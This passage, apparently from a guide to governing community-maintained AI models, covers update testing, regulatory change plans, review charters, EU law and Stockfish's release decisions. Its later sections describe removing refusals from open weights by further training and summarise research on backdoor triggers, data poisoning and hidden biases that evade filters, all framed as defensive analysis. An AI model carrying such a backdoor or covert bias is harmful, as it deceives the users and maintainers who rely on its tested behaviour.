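Ricci and colleagues try to prevent flips during training in classifiers that have to learn new categories, which can start to outscore the old ones. Their method adds a fixed bonus to the score of every new category during training. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3.0 for "cat", an old category, and 2.5 for "lynx", a new one. With a bonus of 1, "lynx" scores 3.5, so training has to push "cat" higher. The bonus is removed after training, which leaves "cat" with a wider lead. To avoid neglecting the new categories, the model also learns from two other models, the old version and a new one trained normally on everything.

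The method reduced negative flips from 14.04% of cases to 9.26% on CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, and from 9.15% to about 6% on ImageNet. One variant achieved the ImageNet reduction with slightly fewer errors overall than normal training. Another produced about as few flips, but its overall error was 34.12%, compared with 32.88% for normal training. The method also requires training an extra model, which a volunteer project may not be able to afford.

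Weight interpolation needs less training. Irankhah and Arif cite a 2024 proposal by Schumann and colleagues to use it to reduce flips while keeping an update's gains. In its simplest form, maintainers add only part of the update's change to the old weights, much as $\lambda$ scales contributors' changes in a merge. Adding less of the change keeps the model closer to its old behaviour but usually gives up some of the improvement.

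Irankhah and Arif's own experiments show that avoiding flips can mean giving up improvements. They replaced a keyword search tool with newer neural ones and counted the questions for which each found a relevant passage. On a set of 3,452 questions, one replacement succeeded on 1,274 that the old tool had missed, but failed on 97 of the 1,600 where the old tool had succeeded. Combining the two tools' rankings, while still returning ten passages, cut these flips to 23. It also cut the newly answered questions to 896, so the combination gave up about five fixes for every flip it avoided. On another question set, alternating between the two tools' results reduced flips and improved the overall gain, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Maintainers should measure it before setting a strict limit on flips.

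### Floors for small groups

A floor is hardest to test for the groups that most need one, because small groups have few test cases. Suppose the candidate fixes $f$ cases in a group of $n$ and breaks $b$. The typical error in the measured change is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{f + b - (f-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

In a group of 100 patients with five fixes and five breaks, the measured change is zero and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 times this error gives a 95% lower limit of −5.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with both no change and a loss of five points.

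Maintainers have to decide who benefits from this doubt. A strict rule requires proof that there is no serious loss, so the lower limit has to be above the floor. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A lenient rule requires only that there is no proof of a loss. For a group of 100, a floor of −5 and changes in about 10% of cases, the approximate chances of passing are:

| Rule | Candidate with no real change | Candidate with a real loss of 5 points |
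|---|---|---|
| Proof of no serious loss | 47% | 5% |
| No proof of loss | 95% | 53% |

The strict rule blocks a harmless update about half the time, and the lenient rule lets a harmful one through about half the time. Under the lenient rule, groups with fewer test cases also get less protection, which gives maintainers a reason not to collect more. The strict rule instead gives contributors who want an update accepted a reason to help find test cases. But when it blocks a good update, everyone else has to keep using a worse model.

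With about 250 cases in the group, a harmless candidate passes the strict rule 80% of the time. A floor of −2 would need about 1,550 cases. If maintainers cannot collect enough cases, they can combine similar groups, accept a wider floor, or ask an expert to examine every negative flip, which is practical when there are only a few. The strict rule makes most sense where an error could cause serious harm, and the lenient rule where users can easily notice and correct mistakes.

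### Agreeing on updates with a regulator

Medical regulators have made advance agreement a formal procedure. Manufacturers used to need a new application for any significant change to an approved AI device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its intended updates and how it will test them, and the regulator approves the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release those updates without applying again.

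The current US version is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. A plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

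The IMDRF document, which regulators completed in August 2026, sets out similar principles for other countries, though not all of them accept such plans. Changes have to stay within the device's original purpose. The plan should include a way to block the release of any change that misses the agreed criteria, and manufacturers should consider the effect of changes both individually and combined. Revising the plan usually requires fresh approval, which makes it harder to relax a criterion after a disappointing result.

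*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under one of these plans. Fibresolve analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. Version 2 added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software reverts to version 1. The plan set a floor of −10 percentage points for both sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software clears).

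The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.2 to +9.1 points. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.7. Both lower limits were well above −10 points, so version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, so given the published figures, version 2 must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. This is a negative flip rate of 0.9% among the 222 patients version 1 classified correctly.

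This is good evidence that the update did little harm, but weak evidence that it helped. The floor was also low. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and a ten-point loss would have meant missing about eight of those 34. The plan called for checks that version 2 was not inferior in subgroups, but the paper treats these results as exploratory because many groups were too small. The same 300 patients had been used to validate version 1, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes Fibresolve.

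According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one of these plans, and more than half of those 28 were in radiology. That count predates the current guidance, so the share may have risen since. The rules for newer kinds of model are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

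A community project could borrow the procedure by publishing a list of routine updates, such as adding another hospital's data, and the tests that each must pass. Unlike a manufacturer, which decides what to develop next, a community can't predict what volunteers will offer, so unusual contributions would still need individual criteria. A volunteer project also has no regulator to stop it from changing its rules. It could provide part of that protection by requiring a notice period before any change to the criteria takes effect and applying the old criteria to candidates already in testing.

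*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (Scaldaferri, Puca and colleagues, 2026) outlines how a European hospital consortium with 21 partners might update a shared risk score. The team would freeze the candidate update, test it on patients from a later period or another region, and apply limits set in advance for subgroups. The partners would also agree beforehand who can approve a release and what happens if a site departs from the common rules. The project doesn't yet have a validated model, so the scheme remains untested.

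### When a release can't be recalled

Safety conditions need to be stricter for published weights than for a model that runs only on its maker's servers, because nobody can recall published weights. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, and a fault makes one in a million harmful. If the maker of a hosted model fixes the fault after ten days, users get about ten harmful answers. If the weights are public, and users replace half the copies after ten days but keep using the rest, they get about 188 in the first year. To keep the expected harm the same, the publisher would have to make such a fault about 19 times less likely to get through testing.

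People can also change published weights. Developers normally train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short run of further training can remove those refusals. A model made of separate modules may be even easier to alter. Morrison and colleagues, for example, trained a safety expert as one of their modules, and anyone running the model can try leaving it out. A safety score for the weights as published is therefore an optimistic estimate of how safe the model will be once others can change it.

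A release rule for open weights should include tests of altered copies. Testers could use a fixed amount of computing to try to remove the safeguards, then measure what the model can do. If the altered copy gives substantial help with something catastrophic, the original's good behaviour does not justify releasing it. A model that never learned the dangerous material is safer in this respect than one that learned it and refuses to discuss it, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But passing the test shows only that the safeguards withstood that amount of effort, and someone with more data or computing may still defeat them.

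It is reasonable to judge a candidate by the danger it adds, since refusing it achieves little if people can already alter the current release to do the same thing. But small additions of danger can accumulate, so the rule also needs an absolute limit on dangerous abilities. A project can also run a candidate on its own servers for a trial period before publishing the weights, so that it can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

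### A complete rule and a candidate that fails it

Suppose the five hospitals with the collapsed-lung model have a candidate ready. The university now holds 4,000 test X-rays, because a set of 1,000 would include only 100 from the smallest hospital. The current release gets 3,520 of the 4,000 right and the candidate gets 3,584. The candidate must meet every condition. All "lower limits" are 95% limits, calculated as in the section on small groups.

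| Condition | Requirement | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gain | At least 1 point, with a lower limit above 0 | +1.6 points, lower limit +0.9 | Pass |
| Negative flips | At most 5% of cases the current release gets right | 132 of 3,520, or 3.75% | Pass |
| Detection of collapsed lungs | Lower limit of the change above −4 points | +1.0 points, lower limit −1.1 | Pass |
| Each hospital | Lower limit of the change above −4 points | Hospital 5 has a lower limit of −4.7 | **Fail** |
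| Urgent cases | No misses in a separate set of 300 large collapses | No misses | Pass |
| Privacy | An agreed attack on the weights recovers no patient's image | No images recovered | Pass |
| Running cost | At most 5 seconds per X-ray on a standard hospital computer | 3.1 seconds | Pass |
| Documentation | Complete record of data, recipe, licence, tests and known weaknesses | Complete | Pass |

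The results for each hospital show where the problem lies:

| Hospital | Test X-rays | Fixed | Broken | Change (points) | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 62 | 34 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 28 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 800 | 38 | 24 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 600 | 29 | 21 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 400 | 17 | 25 | −2.0 | −4.7 |

Under this rule, the hospitals can't release the candidate. It would have passed on a total weighted by number of X-rays, because Hospital 5 supplies only a tenth of them. It would also have passed a lenient floor, since 25 breaks against 17 fixes could easily be due to chance.

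The candidate failed because the evidence about Hospital 5 was too uncertain. The measured loss of two points was smaller than the four that the partners agreed to tolerate. If the university collected another 400 X-rays from Hospital 5 and found the same proportions of fixes and breaks, the lower limit would rise to −3.9 and the candidate would pass. Since a retest gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck, the partners should decide in advance whether to allow one, how many new X-rays it needs, and how much stricter the limit should be to compensate for the extra attempt.

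## How a review committee accepts or rejects an update

The five hospitals' release rule blocks their candidate because the evidence about Hospital 5 is too uncertain. The other four hospitals would probably gain from the update, so someone is likely to propose an exception. If a simple majority can grant one, the four can outvote the fifth, and the floor no longer protects Hospital 5's patients. The hospitals therefore need a charter, a short document that specifies who decides, how they decide and which rules they may waive.

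### What a charter has to settle

Contributors usually understand the model best, but they also want their own work accepted. A committee therefore needs some members who use the model but don't help build it. Fixed terms let a project replace members without accusing anyone of doing a bad job. If terms end in different years, some members will always remember why the committee set its current rules.

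*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the unusually detailed rules of the volunteer project of the same name, which maintains software and a common format for reporting AI test results. The project doesn't maintain a model, but anyone can propose a change and many people may depend on the outcome. A steering group of maintainers and at most two outside advisers decides the most important changes. Members must declare conflicts of interest in the public discussion, for example when a proposal affects their employer's model, but the rules don't require them to abstain.

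A stricter rule that excluded all interested members would leave nobody to vote, because every hospital has an interest in every release of the collapsed-lung model. The charter can instead let hospitals vote as users of the model, but exclude a hospital from the vote on any update for which it supplied the data.

The quorum, the number of members who must take part, matters as much as the majority. In a committee of five with a quorum of three, two votes can be enough to release a model. Requiring a majority of all members raises the minimum to three.

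A voting rule that makes updates easier to block stops more faulty updates but also more sound ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a hidden fault and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound update. If a single objection blocks an update, the committee stops 94% of faulty updates and 27% of sound ones. If blocking takes two objections, it stops 65% of faulty updates and 3% of sound ones. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who all read the same test report will often miss the same fault, so it helps to give each reviewer different evidence to check.

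*Evaluation Cards* uses lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes unless a member of the steering group objects in time. The objector must give written reasons and suggest a way to resolve the problem. If discussion fails, the group decides by simple majority, so one member can delay a change but not veto it. If the vote is tied, the group reconsiders after 30 days, and a second tie leaves things as they are.

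Lazy consensus suits volunteers because they don't have to vote on every proposal. But silence counts as agreement, even from members who never read the proposal. If five members each read a random half of the proposals, about one proposal in five will have at most one reader. That may be acceptable for a document that maintainers can correct the next day, but a release of weights should require recorded votes in favour.

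Time limits protect contributors from committees that never answer. For example, a charter can require a first reply within two weeks and specify what happens if none arrives. For a model release, the safest default is to keep the current version, but the contributor should then be able to appeal to someone else.

Appeals need limits too. If contributors can appeal simply because they disagree, every rejected update gets a second chance to pass by luck. A narrower right of appeal covers only factual errors, broken procedures and new evidence, and people who didn't vote the first time decide the appeal. Under the rules of *Evaluation Cards*, disputes go to the steering group, which also decides major proposals, so contributors can't appeal its decisions to an independent body.

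The charter should list which criteria the committee may waive. The hospitals could allow a two-thirds majority to waive the limit on running time, require Hospital 5's consent before anyone waives its floor, and allow no exception for urgent cases.

### Who legally releases the model

The committee that approves a release may not be an organisation that can sign a contract or answer a regulator, so the charter has to name the person or body that publishes the model and takes legal responsibility for it.

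The EU AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines the provider as the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Making a model available for download counts as placing it on the market.

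The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A chess network and a model that only detects collapsed lungs both fall outside this definition, although medical-device law may still apply to the second. Shared language models can fall on either side of the threshold. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight for each token. The FlexOlmo team's public model, with seven billion weights and a trillion training tokens, therefore took about $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than half the threshold. Training it on three trillion tokens would have put it over. The threshold is only indicative, and a model below it can still qualify if it handles a wide enough range of tasks.

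artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) covers joint projects. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. Uploading the model to someone else's site doesn't make the host its provider. A loose group of volunteers with no coordinator is harder to place, so it is safer for a university or foundation to agree to publish the model in its own name.

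Open-source providers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. Every open-source provider still needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of the training data. A review committee can't approve an honest summary unless contributors have recorded where their data came from, which is another reason to enforce the origin clause.

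A project can lose these exemptions through its licence or its funding. A licence that limits a model to research or non-commercial use doesn't count as open source under the guidelines. Charging for updates or showing advertisements beside a hosted copy can count as making money from the model. The exemptions also don't cover models classed as a systemic risk under the Act, and any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to be in that class.

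People who modify someone else's model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, the limit is $3 \times 10^{23}$, far more than an ordinary adapter needs. Modifiers who exceed the limit generally have to document only their own changes and new training data, but those who modify a systemic-risk model take on all the duties for such models. The count includes computation used to generate synthetic data, even if the developers later discard it, so a project that works like InstructLab can't count only the final training run.

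Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that the one-third threshold applies only to these outsiders. When the original provider keeps developing a model, the result is legally still the same model. A community that maintains its own model therefore has to keep the whole model's documents up to date, while a group that forks it and makes small changes usually has no provider duties. If contributors give changed weights to the project without publishing them, the duties also appear to stay with the project, because the contributors haven't placed anything on the market.

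The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How three projects divide the work

In InstructLab, volunteers called triagers examined each submission first, but only a second group, the approvers, could merge it. *Triaging contributions* starts with simple checks, such as whether the automatic tests passed. Triagers then had to judge whether the examples could improve the model and whether a language model could learn the skill.

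Triagers used labels to show what should happen next. One label meant that a submission went back to its contributor for changes, and another meant that it was on hold for legal advice. A triager who was unsure asked the other triagers first and then the approvers. Submissions that touched on safety always went to the approvers, however good they looked. Triagers could mark a submission as rejected, but they had to pass it to the approvers with an explanation, so a single triager's rejection was never final.

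The guide also lists reasons for rejection. A submission could fail because the current model could already answer the questions, the sample answers skipped the reasoning, the examples didn't match the skill, or a chatbot had obviously written the answers. A published list like this shows contributors what to fix and makes disagreements between reviewers easier to settle, since they can argue about a particular reason.

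In the guide to InstructLab's two-level review, the reasons for approving a submission are that it meets all the criteria and that software can generate more training examples from it. The guide's instructions for reviewers don't include comparing a retrained model with the current release, so a contribution could pass both levels and still make the model worse. A project with this kind of review therefore needs a second decision once the retrained model is ready.

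The BioImage Model Zoo needs only one decision per model because the models in its collection are independent of each other. According to its *Manage new model contributions* (2022), each upload automatically creates a proposal, and software checks whether the files are valid. A reviewer then checks the model's name, authors, tags and documentation, which must explain the training data and how to validate the results. At least one administrator must approve the proposal, but nobody has to show that the model is more accurate than those already in the collection.

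If a model needs repair, the reviewer can mark that version as "blocked" and merge the proposal anyway. The site doesn't publish the faulty version, but the record stays in place and the contributor can upload a corrected one. AI4Life's *Release of the New BioImage Model Zoo Website* describes a later redesign that tests models during upload, so contributors can find errors before review. Reviewers can also edit and approve submissions together on the site.

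A health-data project in Japan gives its committee much wider powers. *Creating a general-purpose generative model for healthcare data* (Maruyama, Bito et al., 2025) describes a model that estimates missing health measurements from known ones. The consumer-goods company Kao and the AI company Preferred Networks built it from several clinical studies and commercial health records. The public doesn't contribute to the model, but the committee has to balance the interests of patients, data owners, companies that build on the model and their customers.

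The committee meets monthly, decides which of more than 2,000 health attributes the model covers, approves each release and assesses risks. Its members include life scientists, clinical-study experts, data scientists and marketers. The paper doesn't mention a seat for the people whose data trained the model, so members with other roles have to represent them.

The committee's clearest recorded intervention concerned privacy. As the model became more accurate, an outsider might have been able to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The committee recommended a test for this, which the usual accuracy measures would not have prompted. The developers ran a preliminary test, found no immediate sign of an exploitable risk, and said a fuller evaluation was still needed.

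The project published eight models between December 2022 and May 2025, enough time for about 30 monthly meetings. Maruyama and colleagues list the published models but no rejected candidates, so their paper doesn't show how often the committee rejected one. The companies also run the model on their own servers, so the committee can watch how customers use it, which a committee that publishes weights can't do.

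### More scrutiny for wider changes

Sending every correction to a full committee wastes time, and letting one maintainer approve everything is risky, so *Evaluation Cards* sorts changes into three classes. The last column of this table lists suggested equivalents for a shared model.

| Class of change | Approval needed | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial, such as a typo or a bug fix that doesn't alter results | One maintainer | Correcting the documentation |
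| Implementation, such as a change to the software behind the format | One maintainer and 7 days for comments | Retraining by the agreed recipe and meeting every release criterion |
| Substantive, such as a new field or a change in what a result means | A written proposal, 21 days for comments and the steering group's lazy consensus | Changing the release criteria, the licence or the intended use |

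A proposal for a substantive change must explain the reasons for it, the alternatives, the effects on users and the plan for introducing it. Reuel and colleagues published these rules together with the project, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

Changes to models are harder to sort because a small edit can have a large effect. Changing one number in a training recipe, such as the step size, can alter every weight. Maintainers should therefore classify a change by what it could affect, and move it up a class if the tests show something unexpected. A routine retraining that causes many negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) deserves a wider discussion even if the average score improves.

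Comment periods also limit how often a project can accept updates. If every update builds on the last and needs 21 days of comments, the project can accept at most 17 a year, or 52 if the period is seven days. Maintainers can save time by collecting comments while the tests run, although people have to comment again if the results are surprising.

Contributors have an incentive to describe their changes as minor, since minor changes get less review. InstructLab's rules for shared design documents and policies guarded against this. One maintainer could approve a trivial change, but any other change needed two maintainers to approve it and a third to confirm that enough people had reviewed it. Any maintainer could also ask for a full vote of the project's Oversight Committee, so the person proposing a change couldn't control how much scrutiny it received.

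Established projects seem to write detailed working rules first and formal structures later. In *From Collaboration to Regulation*, Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026) studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three communities that maintain software for building neural networks. They sorted the rules in 109 documents into 17 themes and examined 1,754 recorded edits to those documents. Excluding rewording and other minor edits, they found 265 changes to the rules.

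Instructions for submitting and reviewing work generally came first and changed often. Rules about who could hold a role and how people got one tended to come later and change less. Of the 265 changes, 120 refined an existing procedure. PyTorch, for example, first told contributors to keep revising until the team accepted their work. It later told reviewers who had asked for changes to look again within 24 hours of the contributor's reply, because "they are blocked on you".

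The study ends in December 2024 and covers only written rules. Qiu and colleagues note that some documents described arrangements that were already in use, so the real sequence may differ from the one on paper. They derive 33 recommendations from the documents but didn't test whether following the recommendations leads projects to make better decisions. All three projects survived and grew large, so their histories can't show how many others failed because nobody knew who was in charge.

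Model projects have less freedom to postpone decisions about governance, because nobody can recall published weights. If a project publishes weights before agreeing who may approve a release, its first release could be its most serious mistake. It can work out the details of review later, but before publishing it needs to settle how release votes and waivers work and who legally releases the model.

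The three communities also ask people to propose large changes before building them. TensorFlow assigns each proposal a sponsor to guide it and a committee to recommend whether to adopt it. Proposing changes first suits model projects well, because training runs can be expensive and a contributor whose recipe is rejected at the proposal stage avoids paying for one.

### What judgment adds to tests

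Stockfish has some of the most rigorous tests of any community project, but its guide warns contributors that passing them doesn't guarantee acceptance. A maintainer still reviews each change, and a complicated one must bring a significant benefit. The guide discourages patches that add ten or more lines of code. For changes that only reorganise the code, it says acceptance depends more on the maintainers' knowledge, experience and "sensibility".

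This makes sense because the tests measure only playing strength. Two changes may each gain 1 Elo in matches even though one alters a single number and the other adds 50 lines that every later contributor has to understand.

Reviewers also have to check that the cited tests were run on the submitted code. Stockfish reversed a change on 19 May 2026 because its cited tests were for different code. Next Chess Move records that the accepted version had passed the long test for harm but failed the short one. The reversal also revealed that these were the wrong tests, since the version changed how the program worked and should have faced the stricter test for new features. Anyone who compared the tested code with the submitted code could have seen both mistakes before the merge.

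### Why Stockfish removed its small network

Two weeks earlier, Stockfish had accepted a change that failed both of its tests. The program had been using two neural networks, a large one for most positions and a small, faster one for positions where one side was far ahead in material. In January 2024, the developers trained the small network only on these positions, according to the description reproduced in Bandihole's *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev*.

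On 4 May 2026, the developer anematode removed the small network and reported that the change had failed both tests (anematode, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*). The tests compared the program without the small network against the current version, using the simplification bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 normalized Elo.

| Test | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
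| Very long games | 386,998 | 99,181 | 99,760 | 188,057 | −0.5 Elo (±0.5) |
| Short games | 33,696 | 8,492 | 8,795 | 16,409 | −3.1 Elo (±1.9) |

The estimates and their approximate 95% margins follow from the published counts. Luck may have slightly exaggerated both losses, especially in the test that stopped much sooner, just as it exaggerates the gains of accepted changes.

anematode gave practical reasons for accepting the loss. The large network's design had advanced while the small one kept its old form, so developers had to maintain two designs, train two networks and keep extra code to handle their different sizes.

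On anematode's computer, removing the small network made the program about 2.5% slower, which should normally have weakened its play more than the tests showed. anematode inferred that the small network had been evaluating some positions badly, and that the large network's more accurate evaluations made up for part of the lost speed. One of the long test games supported this. The old version seemed to misjudge a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break, because it sent every position of that kind to the small network.

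That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The slowdown figure comes from one developer's machine, and anematode thought the slowdown was probably larger on other processors. A single game can show that the small network made a mistake, but not how often it did so.

Some of the promised benefit came six days later, when Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*, deleted another piece of code that only the small network had needed. Every later change to the network design also has to support one fewer network.

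The project had made a similar decision before. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* describes the removal of the hand-written rules, about a quarter of the program, that Stockfish used to judge positions before it had neural networks. Three matches of 100,000 games each showed a loss of between 1.7 and 2.35 Elo, and the developers judged that the rules were no longer worth maintaining. They also suggested that removing them could lead to faster, less accurate networks for certain positions. The small network, which came later, was of this kind, so removing the rules may have helped make room for a useful experiment.

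There are good arguments against such exceptions. Volunteers gave computing time for more than 420,000 games, and the maintainers then overruled the result. A contributor whose own simplification fails by half an Elo may reasonably ask why it isn't accepted too. Nobody measured how much maintenance the change would save, so it is hard to say what loss would have been too large. Ten such exceptions would also add up to a loss of about 5 Elo.

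The decision still looks reasonable. The loss in very long games was tiny, the developers published it, and they can restore the small network from the project's history if the choice turns out badly. Stockfish 19, which came out later in 2026 without the small network, is still clearly stronger than its predecessor. But the developers were less candid in the release note than in the original record. They wrote that retiring the network improved play in positions where it had underperformed, and left out the average loss.

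Stockfish could make future exceptions fairer by deciding in advance how much playing strength it will give up for a simplification. For example, it might accept a loss of up to 1 Elo in very long games for removing a whole network, with a yearly limit on the total loss. It would also need a limit for short games, where this removal lost more Elo. Contributors would then know how large a loss is acceptable before they test a simplification.

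The Stockfish case is a poor precedent for medical models. Stockfish's users share the small loss, and most will never notice it. If the hospitals waived Hospital 5's floor, the possible harm would fall on one group of patients while the benefits went mostly to others. Saving the maintainers some work can't justify that.

### Recording the decision

anematode's note gives the test results and the reasons, and thanks six people by name for discussing the change. It doesn't record whether any of them objected. A fuller decision record would preserve the disagreement as well, so that a later committee can tell whether the objectors were right.

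Suppose the hospitals' charter lets a majority waive a hospital's floor only if that hospital agrees, and allows one retest after a narrow failure. Hospital 4 supplied the new data for the candidate. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Release the candidate and waive the floor for Hospital 5. Codes calculated from the files identify both model versions and the test set. |
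| Evidence | The candidate gets 3,584 of 4,000 X-rays right and the current release 3,520. At Hospital 5 it fixes 17 cases and breaks 25. The lower limit there is −4.7 points, below the floor of −4. |
| Interests | Hospital 4 supplied the new data and doesn't vote. |
| Vote | Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 support the waiver. Hospital 5 opposes it. |
| Decision | Return the candidate for more testing. The waiver fails without Hospital 5's consent. |
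| Reasons | The results are compatible with a serious loss for Hospital 5's patients, and more X-rays can reduce the doubt. |
| Dissent | Hospitals 1 and 2 note that the measured loss is only two points. Delay keeps a weaker model in use at their sites, where the gain is clearest. |
| Conditions | The university collects 800 more X-rays from Hospital 5 and adds them to the first 400. The retest uses a 97.5% lower limit instead of 95%. |
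| Appeal | Within 30 days, on errors of fact or procedure, to two people who took no part in the vote. |
| Legal releaser | The university, if the candidate passes. |

If the new X-rays show the same proportions of fixes and breaks, the lower limit will be about −3.8 points and the candidate will pass. The stricter limit only partly offsets the added risk of a second attempt. A candidate with a true loss of four points had about a 5% chance of passing the first test and has about a 2.5% chance of passing the second, so its overall chance is at most 7.5%. The hospitals could have kept the total at 5% by using the stricter limit both times.

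The committee should write the record before the retest. If members wait, those who opposed the waiver may remember being more confident than they were, and the committee may adjust the conditions to fit the new data. The record should stay public even if the candidate fails. *Evaluation Cards* permanently keeps every substantive proposal, including those rejected by its steering group or withdrawn by their authors, so the next person with the same idea can see what went wrong and what evidence might change the decision.

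## Guarding against dishonest, harmful and machine-written contributions

The hospitals' review process assumes that every site describes its data truthfully and that the people supporting an update are who they appear to be. A project that accepts contributions from strangers also needs rules that work when someone lies or when an honest site unknowingly sends something faulty.

### How a harmful contribution passes the tests

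A test set shows only how a model behaves on the inputs it contains. Someone can train a model to give wrong or dangerous answers only when the input includes a particular phrase or mark, called a trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, there is about a 0.4% chance that any of the hospitals' 4,000 test X-rays includes it, so a candidate could meet every release criterion and still have a backdoor.

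Corrupted data can also do harm without a trigger, for example by teaching the model false claims about a subject that the tests don't cover. Some contributors may leave the model alone and instead report false scores that nobody else has measured. One person with ten accounts can look like ten independent supporters, or provide ten apparently separate confirmations of the same result.

### How little corrupted data it can take

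Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that corrupting the larger language models they tested took about as few documents as corrupting the smaller ones. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the average document in the largest model's training text is 1,000 tokens long, a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

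However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as stealing data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they could. When corrupted documents made up 0.01% of the training data or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training, though each setting was tested with only one training run. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

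Projects that train on web pages take in text from people who never submitted anything to them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to leave comments on a large sample of web pages would end up in a typical training set after filtering. In their experiments, such comments made small models favour one company over another. Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of this bias from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about eleven times larger kept less than 15%.

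Filtering the data more carefully may not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary-looking answers that gave them a hidden bias in favor of a country, a religion or a politician. None of the 11 data filters they tried reliably prevented this, including one that used a language model given a full description of the attack. The effect depended on the share of corrupted examples rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Limiting the share of training data one contributor may supply should therefore help against this kind of corruption, though it would do little against the kind that needs only 250 documents.

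Maintainers can also miss a problem by checking contributions one at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that included the name Michael, which had appeared only with the original 5,000 lists. The clean lists probably helped the model connect German with the name by showing it the same task without the name or the behaviour. A reviewer who trained a model on the suspicious lists alone would have found nothing wrong, so maintainers also need to examine the model trained on the final mixture. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of finished models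 sometimes revealed their attack, but worked less well when the attack depended on a trigger.

### What the main defences can establish

A hash is a code calculated from a file's contents, so maintainers can use it to confirm that the file they release is the one they tested. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Comparing hashes would have exposed the mistake in Stockfish's reversed change, whose tests were for different code. The 12-character codes in Stockfish's file names prevent accidental mix-ups, but a determined person could create two files with the same short code, so security checks should use the full hash. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a file is harmless.

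Some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. A project can avoid this by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which hold numbers and their descriptions. This protects the reviewer's computer but doesn't make the model's behaviour safer. People may also run harmful code that comes with the weights. A security advisory quoted by longform.social describes a fake model page that told users to run a script. The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, most of them probably fake, so a project can't rely on a model's popularity instead of reviewing it.

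New files should first go into quarantine on an isolated computer with no internet access, passwords or patient data. A waiting period before release gives other people time to examine them, but a backdoor can go undetected however long the wait is if nobody uses its trigger.

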